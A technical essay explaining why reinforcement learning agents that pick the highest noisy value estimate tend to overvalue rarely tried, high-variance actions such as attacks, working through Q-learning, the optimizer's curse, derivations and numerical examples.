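# Why value overestimation concentrates on rarely tried, high-variance aggressive actions

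## The argument and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its estimate of what that action is worth. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. But every estimate has some error, so picking the highest one favours actions whose value the agent has overestimated. Researchers have known about this bias since at least 1993.

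A further argument extends this point to conflict. Agents rarely try attacks, defections and escalations, and the results vary widely between attempts. Their value estimates are therefore least reliable for these actions, and an agent that acts on its estimates without correcting for this should fight too often. Part of this argument can be proved, and the rest depends on which game the agent plays and how it learns.

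### An agent that can negotiate or attack

Suppose an agent meets a rival repeatedly, each time choosing to negotiate or attack. Negotiating gives a reward of 5 or 1, with equal probability, for an average of 3. Attacking gives 10 if the agent wins and −6 if it loses, also with equal probability, for an average of 2. The agent doesn't know any of these numbers. For the first 400 rounds, it follows a fixed schedule of 396 negotiations and 4 attacks and records the results. From round 401, it chooses for itself.

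The agent needs to estimate each action's *action value*, which is the total future reward it can expect after taking that action in a given situation. If no round affects later ones, the action values are 3 for negotiating and 2 for attacking, so an agent that chose by the true values would never attack. This agent can only estimate them by averaging its past results. Its estimate for negotiating is reliable, because an average over 396 tries will almost certainly fall between 2.7 and 3.3. Its estimate for attacking is much less reliable, because it comes from only four tries. These can produce anywhere from zero to four wins, for an average of −6, −2, 2, 6 or 10. The probability of three or four wins is 5/16.

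The *greedy action* is the action with the highest current estimated value. Four attacks can produce sixteen equally likely sequences of wins and losses. The greedy action is to negotiate after eleven of them and to attack after the other five. In those five cases, the agent values attacking at 6.8 on average, but the true value is 2. The difference of 4.8 is the *overestimate when chosen*, which is the average of estimated value minus true value over only the cases in which the agent chooses the action. The averaging itself is sound, because the estimate for attacking averages exactly 2 across all sixteen sequences. The error shows up only among the agents that go on to attack.

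A second measure, *maximization bias*, applies to the whole choice rather than to one action. It is the expected highest estimate minus the highest true value. In this example the highest estimate averages about 4.2 and the highest true value is 3, so the bias is about 1.2.

A purely greedy agent never returns to an action that looks worse than the alternative, so most learners also explore. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action. With two actions and ε at 0.02, an agent that prefers negotiation attacks in one round out of a hundred on average, which is the rate in the timetable above.

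Most conflicts do not end after one round. An attack changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice, and its value has to include whatever comes later. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, deals with this by updating its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here Q(s,a) is the current estimate for action a in situation s. The agent takes the action, receives the reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. The target is r plus γ times the highest estimated value among the actions available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The step size α sets how far the old estimate then moves towards the target. If nothing follows the action and α is one divided by the number of tries so far, the rule reduces to the plain average that the negotiating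 agent used.

The formula takes a maximum over estimates, so the agent selects the highest estimate when it learns as well as when it acts. *Bootstrapping* means updating the value of one action from the estimated values of the actions that follow it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) describe in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* how bootstrapping carries an overestimate back to earlier actions.

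### The argument in five steps

An *aggressive action*, in what follows, is an attack, defection or escalation against another agent, whatever its true value. The argument then runs:

1. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose one that it has overestimated.
2. Other things being equal, this tendency is strongest for the action whose estimator variance is largest.
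3. Agents have tried aggressive actions only a few times, and the payoffs of those actions vary widely.
4. The agent acts on the error before further experience corrects it.
5. So the agent attacks more often than the true action values warrant.

*Estimator variance* in the second premise is how much the estimated value would vary if the agent repeated its learning. For a plain average, it equals the *payoff variance* divided by the *sample count*. Payoff variance is how much an action's outcome varies from one try to the next, and sample count is how many times the agent has tried the action and seen the result. In the example, estimator variance is 64 divided by 4, or 16, for attacking and 4 divided by 396, or about 0.01, for negotiating.

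Premises 1 and 2 are mathematical results that apply to anyone who picks the highest of several noisy estimates, whether of oil leases or job candidates. A small case illustrates the proof. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), which models hiring panels, grant committees and similar systems, considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. One bidder knows the value exactly, and the other nine have noisy estimates. The well-informed bidder wins only if all nine others guess low, which happens about once in five hundred auctions. Negotiation, which the agent has tried 396 times, is like the well-informed bidder. If the agent had nine untested and equally good alternatives, it would almost never negotiate, and whatever it did instead would, on average, turn out worse than it had estimated.

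The same mathematics also produces underestimates. Arbuzov lists the familiar pattern that small units fill both ends of a ranking, since a small sample can come out far too low as easily as far too high. An action tried only four times is a small unit. In five of the sixteen sequences above, the agent's estimate for attacking is 6 or 10, and in another five it is −2 or −6. An agent in the second group has no reason to attack again, so it may never discover its mistake. This is the hot stove effect (the lasting undervaluation of options that an agent avoids after bad early results). Premises 1 and 2 let us predict which errors will be present among the actions an agent chooses. They don't imply that agents overestimate rarely tried actions in general, and a plain average from a fixed timetable doesn't overestimate them when all cases are counted.

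Whether premise 3 holds depends on the game. The example satisfies it only because of its timetable and payoffs. In a game where everyone attacks constantly, the sample count for attacking is large and the estimate is good. Rarity alone isn't enough either, because if an attack always had a payoff of exactly 2, one try would settle its value. For the premise to hold, attacks need both few tries and erratic payoffs, or enough of one to make up for the lack of the other. Whether peaceful actions do better on both counts has to be checked game by game.

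The example shows how much depends on premise 4, which is about training methods. Suppose the agent won three of its four attacks, so its estimate for attacking is 6. It attacks in round 401 and loses, and the average drops to 3.6. That is still above 3, so it attacks again. If it loses again, the average drops to 2 and the agent goes back to negotiating. The two attacks caused by the overestimate have corrected it. Suppose instead that training stopped at round 400. An agent with a *frozen policy*, meaning one whose values no longer change once it is put to use, would keep valuing attacks at 6 and would attack in every later round. Out of a large number of agents trained and frozen this way, 5 in 16 would attack permanently, even though negotiating has the higher expected value.

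Step 5 also needs an assumption that the list leaves out, namely that aggression is usually somewhat worse than the alternative. Noise makes an agent attack too much only if attacking really is the worse option. Suppose both payoffs of an attack rise by 2, so that it yields 12 or −4 and its true value is 4. An agent that knew the true values would now always attack. The learner, with its four tries, wrongly prefers to negotiate in 5 cases out of 16, so the same noise now produces too little aggression. It still expects too much from the attacks it does make (about 6.2 on average, against a true value of 4), so premises 1 and 2 still hold, but the conclusion about behaviour reverses. The missing assumption is plausible where fighting destroys things both sides want, and less so in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain.

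### Where the parts come from

In reinforcement learning, the argument begins with Thrun and Schwartz (1993), who set out in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* to explain why Q-learning often failed when a neural network or similar approximator replaced an exact table of values. Such approximators introduce errors, and Thrun and Schwartz showed that even errors averaging zero produce a systematic overestimate, because the Q-learning update takes the maximum of the estimated action values. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. In one of the less successful set-ups, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest available reward was 1.

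Their noise came from generalising between situations rather than from a shortage of tries, so it isn't quite the noise of premise 3. They also wrote that the overestimate is largest when many actions are about equally good, as when a robot can take any of several similar paths. They expected it to be closer to zero in game playing, because there are usually few good moves and the best one is clearly better than the rest. This limits how far the argument applies to conflict, since moderate noise won't make attacking look attractive if it is plainly terrible. The argument is strongest when the difference between the true values of fighting and not fighting is small compared with the errors in the estimates, as in the example, where the gap is 1 and the typical error is 4.

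Researchers in decision analysis, the discipline of estimating the value of alternatives such as investment projects and recommending the best, reached the same result separately. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to shrink less reliable estimates more. A blog post titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, traces the term to Smith and Winkler.

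Van Hasselt connected the two lines of research in 2010. In *Double Q-learning*, he cited Smith and Winkler's result and attributed Q-learning's poor performance in noisy environments to the maximum in its update. His main example was a roulette game in which the learner could place any of 170 bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, or leave the table for a payoff of $0. After 100,000 rounds of learning, one standard version of Q-learning valued every bet at more than $20. Van Hasselt proposed a *double estimator*, which chooses an action with one set of estimates and values it with another, independent set.

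The roulette result only partly supports the argument about conflict. It shows that overestimation can be enormous and can last, but every round of the experiment updated all the actions together, so the overestimation did not depend on some bets being rarer than others. Van Hasselt stresses that Q-learning can overestimate even actions it has tried often. A trained agent that overvalues attacking may therefore overvalue negotiating by just as much, in which case its choices need not change. In a second experiment, in a small grid world, he notes that ε-greedy exploration helps Q-learning because the agent selects the most overestimated actions more often, which can reduce the error. For premise 4 to hold, overestimation must outpace this correction.

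Reinforcement learning researchers now mostly say "maximization bias" where decision analysts say "optimizer's curse", and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the two as names for one problem. The problem remains unsolved. Nagarajan and colleagues called overestimation "pervasive" in 2025, fifteen years after the double estimator was introduced.

No publication appears to state the whole argument as it applies to conflict. The closest on the technical side is *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (2025), which applies van Hasselt's method to public goods games, where each player can contribute to a common pot or free-ride on the others. The paper notes in an appendix that taking a maximum tends to select actions with higher noise, and it derives Q-learning's general overestimate from this. That covers premise 1 and comes close to premise 2,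 in a setting where players can defect.

*Hawkish Biases*, a chapter by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, reaches a similar conclusion from political psychology. It argues that most of the biases psychologists have found in human judgement push leaders towards hawkish choices, so that leaders find a hawk's advice more persuasive than it deserves to be. Kahneman and Renshon admit that nobody can prove such a bias is to blame for any single decision. Their explanation relies on a bias in how people weigh the case for fighting, whereas the selection effect requires no bias in judgement or preference. The agent with four attacks on record averages its results correctly and has no preference for fighting, but it still attacks in 5 cases out of 16.

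## Why choosing the highest estimate favours the noisiest action

Suppose two actions have the same true value, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. Each estimate is right on average. But if the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the agent then picks an action it has overestimated. The rest of the time both estimates are too low, so the highest estimate is half a point too high on average.

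Smith and Winkler used an example of this kind in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces it and gives a short proof that covers any number of actions and any pattern of errors. Write q for a true value and q̂ for its estimate. Let c be the action the agent chooses, which has the highest estimate, and b the action that is really best. Then in every single case

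$$\hat q_c - q_c \;\ge\; \hat q_c - q_b \;\ge\; \hat q_b - q_b$$

The first inequality holds because no action has a higher true value than b, and the second because no action has a higher estimate than c. When we average over many repetitions of the learning, the right-hand side becomes zero, because the estimate for b is unbiased. The middle becomes the maximization bias, and the left-hand side becomes what Smith and Winkler call the *expected disappointment*, the average of the chosen action's estimate minus its true value. So the bias can't be negative, and the expected disappointment is at least as large as the bias.

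Van Hasselt (2013) shows in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the bias is zero only if every action that is truly best gets the highest estimate every time. This holds when one action is so far ahead that no error could hide its lead, but not when two equally good actions have independent errors. The paper also cites proofs that no estimator of the highest true value is unbiased for all pairs of normal distributions, so a better formula can't remove the bias in general. The true maximum has a sharp corner at the point where one action overtakes the other, and a reasonable estimate can't reproduce that corner because it changes smoothly with the data.

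### The number of options and the gap between them

Smith and Winkler measured the effect with three options whose true values were all zero. The estimates were independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value, was 0.85. It scales with the noise, so for any three such options it is 85% of a standard deviation. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, and each further option adds less than the one before.

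Adding bidders to an auction has the same effect, because the seller in practice takes the highest of their estimates. Arbuzov cites a review of auction research in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four earned part of the profit that theory predicted. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

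Equal true values are the worst case. To see how quickly the problem fades, Smith and Winkler spread the three options out, so that each was better than the next by a fixed gap. The figures they printed in 2006 were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them. Gaps and disappointments are in standard deviations of the estimates:

| Gap between options | Expected disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
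|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With the corrected figures, a gap of one standard deviation removes just over a third of the disappointment, not about three-quarters as the old figures implied. Much of the disappointment can therefore remain even when an attack is noticeably worse than the alternative.

Smith and Winkler blame "an error in the simulation model" and give no details. With options at −1, 0 and 1, the maximization bias is about 0.22, which is the figure they first printed. So the original simulation probably compared the highest estimate with the true value of the best option, when it should have used the true value of the chosen one.

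Maximization bias and disappointment are easy to confuse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies firms that test several versions of a product and launch the one that scores best. It calls the maximization bias the "global" winner's curse and the disappointment the "selective" one, and shows that the disappointment exceeds the maximization bias by exactly the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. In the table, regret at a gap of 1 averages 0.54 − 0.22, or 0.32. The disappointment can therefore be large even when the maximization bias is small, if the agent chooses options much worse than the best one.

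### How two actions share the overestimate

In Smith and Winkler's examples every estimate is equally noisy, so they can't show whether the error concentrates on particular actions. For that, take two actions with true values q₁ and q₂ and a gap d = q₁ − q₂. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors e₁ and e₂, with estimator variances v₁ and v₂. The agent chooses action 1 when the difference between the estimates,

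$$D = d + e_1 - e_2,$$

is above zero. D is itself normal, with mean d and variance v₁ + v₂. Call its standard deviation t, so that t² = v₁ + v₂.

Suppose D turns out larger than d. Either the agent has overestimated action 1 or it has underestimated action 2, and the noisier estimate is the likelier culprit. For normal errors the split is exact. The expected value of e₁, given D, is

$$E[e_1 \mid D] = \frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\,(D-d).$$

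The next step is to average this over the cases in which the agent chooses action 1, counting all other cases as zero. The average of D − d over D > 0, counted this way, is t·φ(d/t), where φ is the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives action 1's contribution to the expected disappointment, and the same steps with the signs reversed give action 2's:

$$\text{contribution of action } i = \frac{v_i}{t}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{t}\right)$$

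The contributions add up to t·φ(d/t). Each action's share of the total is vᵢ/(v₁ + v₂), which does not depend on the gap. This is the exact form of premise 2. If one action has 99 times the estimator variance of the other, it accounts for 99% of the disappointment, whether it is the better or the worse action.

A contribution mixes how often the agent chooses an action with how wrong it is when it does. To get the overestimate when chosen, divide by the probability of the choice, which is Φ(d/t) for action 1 and Φ(−d/t) for action 2, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

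$$\text{overestimate of action 1 when chosen} = \frac{v_1}{t}\cdot\frac{\varphi(d/t)}{\Phi(d/t)}$$

The same expression follows from a more general result by Hennig (2009), in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, who splits the mean of the larger of two normal variables according to which one is larger. The total also agrees with an identity that Charles Clark published in 1961, and that *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026) applies to uncertain terrain heights. In the present notation, Clark's identity is

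$$E[\max(\hat q_1, \hat q_2)] = q_1\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{t}\right) + q_2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{t}\right) + t\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{t}\right).$$

If action 1 is the better one, subtracting q₁ gives a maximization bias of t·φ(d/t) − d·Φ(−d/t). The first term is the expected disappointment. The second is the gap d times the probability of choosing the worse action, which is Berman and colleagues' regret.

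With more than two actions, the split no longer depends only on the actions' variances. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) writes the expected maximum as a sum with one term per action, each covering the cases in which that action has the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and normal, an action's error contributes its estimator variance times the probability density of a tie between its estimate and the best of the others. With two actions, this density is the same for both because they can only tie with each other, so only the variances differ. With three or more, a very noisy action whose true value is far below the rest rarely has an estimate near the highest, and it may contribute less than a less noisy action near the top. Premise 2 therefore needs the qualification "other things being equal".

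The derivation also assumes independent errors. In the opening example, if the two estimates were always wrong in the same direction, both would be too high half the time and too low the other half, and the agent would not be disappointed on average. Similarly, if an agent misjudges how much a disputed territory is worth and uses that figure to value both attacking and negotiating, the shared error doesn't affect which one it chooses. With a covariance of k between the errors, action i contributes in proportion to vᵢ − k instead of vᵢ. Positive correlation reduces the total disappointment, but it doesn't move any of the noisy action's share to the quiet one. If k is larger than the smaller variance, the agent on average underestimates the quiet action when choosing it.

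### Negotiation after 100 tries, attack after 4

Suppose payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 for negotiation and 5 for attack. The agent has negotiated 100 times and attacked 4 times, on a schedule fixed in advance, and it estimates each action's value as the plain average of its payoffs. The estimator variances are 1/100 = 0.01 for negotiation and 25/4 = 6.25 for attack, so t is about 2.50. Attack's share of the expected disappointment is 6.25/6.26, or 99.8%.

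If the two true values are equal, the agent chooses attack half the time, and when it does, it overvalues attack by about 1.99. When it chooses negotiation, it overvalues negotiation by about 0.003. The table gives this case and four others.

| True value of attack, compared with negotiation | Attacks tried | Chance of choosing attack | Overestimate of attack when chosen | Expected disappointment | Regret | Maximization bias |
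|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 4 | 50% | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| equal | 100 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 lower | 4 | 21% | 3.41 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 4 lower | 4 | 5% | 5.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 2 lower | 100 | 0.004% | 2.04 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

In the first two rows the agent expects too much but loses nothing, because both choices are equally good. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* makes the same point about decision analysis in general: the curse is the over-optimistic estimate, which can occur without a bad decision. In the third row the agent does make bad decisions, attacking about one time in five when an agent that knew the true values would never attack.

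With four attacks tried, the expected disappointment and the maximization bias both shrink as attack gets worse, but the overestimate when chosen grows, from 1.99 to 3.41 to 5.05, because it takes a larger error to make a worse action look best. A researcher who measured only the maximization bias would find 0.06 in the fourth row and might see no problem, although every agent in that row that chooses attack is likely to be badly wrong about it.

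The second and fifth rows show the effect of sample count. Raising the number of attacks from 4 to 100, a factor of 25, cuts the overestimate at equal true values by a factor of about 5, the square root of 25. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove a general version for several equally good candidates scored on the same observations. The excess in the winner's total score grows with the square root of the number of observations, so the excess in its average score shrinks by the same factor. If one candidate is better, the bias per observation approaches zero as data accumulate. They also show that if the noise is bounded, another observation adds no bias once the lead is large enough, because no single result can change which candidate is ahead.

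When the true values differ, extra tries help more than the square-root rule suggests. If attack's true value is lower by 2, raising the number of tries from 4 to 100 cuts the chance of choosing it from about one in five to about one in 23,000. Since a modest amount of practice would fix most of the error in this example, the argument about conflict holds only if agents continue to have little experience with attacks.

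Van Hasselt quotes an upper bound on the maximization bias, as do Waltz and Okhrin. For M actions, the bias can't exceed √[((M − 1)/M) × (sum of the estimator variances)]. Here the bound is about 1.77, while the actual bias is 1.00 when the true values are equal. Negotiation's 100 tries help little because the bound depends on the sum of the variances, so one poorly known action is enough to keep it high, however well the agent knows the others.

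The normal distribution is an approximation when an attack can only be won or lost. In the earlier example, the agent had tried attack four times, with payoffs of 10 or −6, and negotiation was worth 1 more than attack on average. The normal formula puts attack's contribution to the expected disappointment at about 1.55, close to the exact 1.5. That contribution is the probability of attacking times the average overestimate when the agent attacks, and the formula is less accurate for each of these. It gives 40% and 3.9, whereas counting the sixteen possible win-loss sequences gives 31% and 4.8. The formulas are exact for normal payoffs at any sample count. For other payoffs with finite variance, they improve as the count rises, so they are least accurate for rarely tried actions.

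With only two actions and normal errors, the chance of choosing an inferior attack rises towards 50% as the variance of its estimate grows, but never exceeds 50%, because an estimate that is almost pure noise beats a known value about half the time. With several kinds of attack, the chance of choosing one of them can exceed 50%. Suppose the agent could attack any of ten targets, each as good as negotiating and each tried four times. Negotiation would have the highest estimate only if nearly every attack had come out below its true value, which happens about one time in a thousand. The agent would overvalue the attack it chose by about 3.85 on average, or 1.54 times the estimates' standard deviation of 2.5.

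*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives saved for the 15 "grounded" programmes and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. The true effects of both groups come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100. Over ten thousand runs, the programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative group and chose the grounded programme with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

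That result goes further than the two-action case, because the noisy options do harm even though they are as good as the others on average. High estimates usually reflect quality in grounded programmes and large errors in speculative ones, and the evaluator loses by ignoring this difference. The preference for noisy options depends on taking estimates at face value, and Arbuzov notes that it reverses if the evaluator shrinks noisier estimates further towards the average.

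### When more tries mean more noise

So far, rarely tried actions have had noisy estimates because the agent has used plain averages. Many reinforcement learning agents instead keep the step size constant, often to keep up with a changing environment. Each new result then moves the estimate by the same fraction of the gap between the two, and fewer tries no longer mean a noisier estimate.

Let the step size be a, the starting value Q₀ and the payoff standard deviation s, and suppose nothing follows the action. After n tries the estimate is a weighted sum of the starting value and the n results. The starting value has weight (1 − a)ⁿ, the latest result has weight a, the one before it a(1 − a), and so on back. If the results are independent, the variance of the estimate is s² times the sum of the squared weights on the results:

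$$s^2 a^2\left[1+(1-a)^2+\dots+(1-a)^{2(n-1)}\right] = s^2\,\frac{a}{2-a}\left[1-(1-a)^{2n}\right]$$

This variance is zero at n = 0, because the estimate is still the starting value, which is the same in every training run. It rises with n and levels off at s²·a/(2 − a). With a step size of 0.1, the estimate is then as noisy as a plain average of 19 results, and further experience doesn't reduce the noise.

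In the running example, a step size of 0.1 makes the variance of the attack estimate rise from 0.75 after 4 tries to 1.32 after 100. With a plain average, the variance falls from 6.25 to 0.25. Suppose the true values and starting estimates of both actions are all 3. With the fixed step size, the agent's overestimate of attack when it chooses attack then grows from about 0.67 after 4 attacks to 0.90 after 100.

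The starting value is usually wrong, and then it matters more than the noise. After four attacks it still has a weight of 0.9⁴, or about 66%, while after 100 negotiations its weight is close to zero. If both values started at 0, the estimate for attack averages about 1.03 when the true value is 3. Assuming normal payoffs, the agent then chooses attack only 1.4% of the time. Even when it does, it overvalues attack by less than 0.2, because unusually high payoffs first have to make up for the low start. If both values started at 10, the estimate for attack averages about 7.6, so the agent nearly always chooses attack and overvalues it by about 4.6. Selection causes almost none of that error, because the agent would overvalue attack by about as much without comparing it to anything.

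So for a learner with a constant step size, trying an action rarely can by itself make its estimate too high or too low, depending on the starting values the programmer chose. The other half of premise 3, about erratic payoffs, is better supported. Attack's payoff variance is 25 times negotiation's, and even after 100 tries of each, attack accounts for about 96% of the expected disappointment.

Experiments confirm that the step size matters, though they measure Q-learning's overall error and don't separate rare actions from common ones. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, used a three-by-three grid in which each step before the goal gave a reward of either −12 or 10. The true value of the starting square was about 0.36. Q-learning overestimated it by 14.43 with a shrinking step size, but by only 0.095 with a constant step size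 of 0.05. Part of that improvement may be due to the starting values. If they were zero, as is common, they were already close to the true value, and a small step size would have kept them close. In blackjack, the constant step size raised the overestimate slightly, from 0.008 to 0.026.

Step size also matters with neural networks, where its counterpart is the learning rate. In *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias*, Chen, Schomaker and Wiering trained small networks to navigate mazes of 100 and 1,000 positions. Q-learning overestimated values at high learning rates and showed no significant overestimation at low ones. Lowering the rate during training also helped. The direction of the effect agrees with the formula, in which a larger a gives a noisier estimate, but the formula can't explain the whole effect. In some of the mazes every move had a fixed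 result, so the errors there must have come from the network and from the way Q-learning bases estimates on other estimates.

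## Where the overestimate is stored when values are learned from later values

So far, the overestimate has appeared only when the agent chooses an action. Bootstrapping adds a second error when the agent updates an action's value from the highest estimate in the next situation. This update adds that situation's maximization bias to the earlier action's estimate, which is then too high on average across repeated learning runs, whether or not the agent ever chooses that action.

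The error at the moment of choice and the stored error can affect different actions, though the five-step argument treats them as one error. The first inflates the value of an action whose own estimate is noisy, while the stored error inflates the value of any action that leads to a situation with noisy options, even if that action's own payoff never varies.

### An action with no noise of its own

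Sutton and Barto's two-state example isolates the stored error. An agent starts in state A and can go right or left. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives 0 but leads to state B, where each of many available actions ends the episode with a random reward, normally distributed with mean −0.1 and variance 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average, so the agent should go right.

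The action "left" always gives the same reward and always leads to B, but Q-learning takes its value from the highest estimate in B. Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has averaged n results for each. The highest of the ten estimates is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, so it averages −0.1 + 1.54/√n. With four tries per action, this average is about 0.67. It stays above zero until the agent has tried each action about 237 times, which takes nearly 2,400 visits to B.

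This example is usually run with an agent that explores at random 10% of the time, so an agent that knew the true values would go left in 5% of episodes. Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right, and late in training it still goes left more than 5% of the time. The step size is constant, so the estimates in B stay noisy however long the agent trains.

Suppose the agent from the opening example has the same 400 rounds on record, but can now move troops to a border before it chooses between negotiating and attacking. The move itself brings no reward or penalty. With no discounting, the maximization bias of 1.2 from that example becomes a stored error, and Q-learning values the move at about 4.2 instead of 3. If the agent doesn't learn any further, the move earns only about 2.7 on average, because in 5 cases out of 16 the agent will wrongly attack after arriving.

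### Uneven errors change the choice

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that overestimates do harm when they differ between situations, because bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which situations are better. Overestimating every value by the same amount doesn't change the agent's choices.

Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, extend the two-state example so that "left" and "right" each lead to their own set of noisy options. For a side with k options, whose payoffs are normal with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ, they prove that the stored overestimate is at least

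$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}}\cdot\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

after N tries per option. The proof assumes a step size of one divided by the number of tries, and a condition on how the agent spreads its tries over the options. The error grows in proportion to the noise but only slowly with the number of options, and it takes four times as many tries to halve the bound.

For example, let "left" lead to two options worth 0.1 each with a standard deviation of 1, and "right" to ten options worth −0.1 each with a standard deviation of 5. If the agent tries every option 25 times and then updates its values for the first step, it values "left" at about 0.21 on average and "right" at about 1.44. On average, it doesn't value "left" above "right" until it has tried each option about 1,270 times.

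### Why every roulette bet had the same error

In van Hasselt's roulette experiment, unlike the two-state example, the noisy actions and the overvalued ones are available in the same state. Every one-dollar bet led back to the same table, and the discount factor was 0.95. The best choice after a bet is to walk away with $0, so the true value of nearly every bet is its expected loss of about 5 cents. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued all 170 bets at between $22.63 and $22.67.

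The bets differ greatly in payoff variance. A bet on a single number returns $36 with probability 1/38, and a bet on a colour returns $2 with probability 18/38. Their variances are

$$36^2\cdot\frac{1}{38}\cdot\frac{37}{38}\approx 33.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^2\cdot\frac{18}{38}\cdot\frac{20}{38}\approx 1.0$$

The values of the two kinds of bet differed by at most 4 cents. If the overestimate stayed with the noisy action, it should have been much larger for the single-number bets than for the other kind.

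The reason is visible in the update. With a step size of 1/n, a bet's value after n rounds is the average of its n targets:

$$Q_n(\text{bet}) = \text{average payoff of that bet} + 0.95\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} M_i$$

Here Mᵢ is the highest estimate at the table after round i. The second term is the same for every bet, because all bets lead back to the same table. After 100,000 rounds, the standard error of the first term is about 2 cents for a bet on a single number and 0.3 cents for a bet on a colour.

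Much of the shared error must have come from the erratic bets in the early rounds. A single-number bet that wins twice in the first ten rounds has an average payoff of $6.20, and at least one of the 38 numbers will probably do this. Its high estimate raises M. The higher M then raises the estimated value of every bet, including the steady ones, which raises M again.

The error then fades very slowly. Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, proved an upper bound on the error with this step size. For high discount factors it shrinks in proportion to

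$$t^{-R(1-\gamma)}$$

where t is the number of updates and R is how often the agent samples its least-tried action divided by how often it samples its most-tried one. In the roulette experiment R is 1, so the exponent is −0.05, and halving the bound takes about a million times as many rounds. If an agent negotiates 99% of the time and attacks 1% of the time, R is about 0.01 and the bound hardly shrinks at all. The actual error may shrink faster, since this is only a guarantee. A step size that gives early rounds less weight also helps: with 1/n^0.8, van Hasselt found values between $9.58 and $9.64.

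The stored error persists if the noise never fades. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes an experiment that added fresh zero-mean random noise to the next situation's values at every update. Q-learning settled on values above the optimal ones. If all actions lead back to the same situation and each maximum is too high by b, the stored error levels off at γb/(1 − γ), or 19b with a discount factor γ of 0.95.

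The roulette learner ranks the bets against each other almost correctly. Its serious mistake is that it values every bet above walking away. Walking away ends the game, so its value includes no later estimate that could inflate it.

### Which attacks gain a stored overestimate

The overestimate of an attack's value therefore depends on whether the interaction continues afterwards and how well the agent knows the options it will have. Suppose negotiating always pays 3 at once and attacking always pays 2. Each then leads to its own set of ten follow-up actions, all with a true value of 0. Their payoffs are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 after negotiation and 5 after an attack. The agent has negotiated 396 times and attacked four times, trying the follow-ups in turn. Its estimates all start at 0, and it uses plain averages without discounting.

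On the first attack, all ten follow-up estimates are still 0, so the target for attacking is correct. By the second attack, the agent has one result, and the highest estimate is the larger of that result and 0, which averages about 2.0. On the third and fourth attacks, the highest estimate averages 3.4 and 4.4. Its average across all four targets is about 2.5, so the agent values attacking at about 4.5, although the true value is 2. Negotiating also gains a stored error, but only about 0.4, which brings its value to 3.4. In about six training runs out of ten, the agent ends up preferring to attack. With two actions and normally distributed errors, the error at the moment of choice could never raise that share above half.

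This example favours the argument about conflict. An agent that rarely attacks has rarely seen what follows an attack, so it knows little about any of its options afterwards. But if the attack destroys the rival and ends the interaction, the attack's value is exactly 2 and the agent never prefers it.

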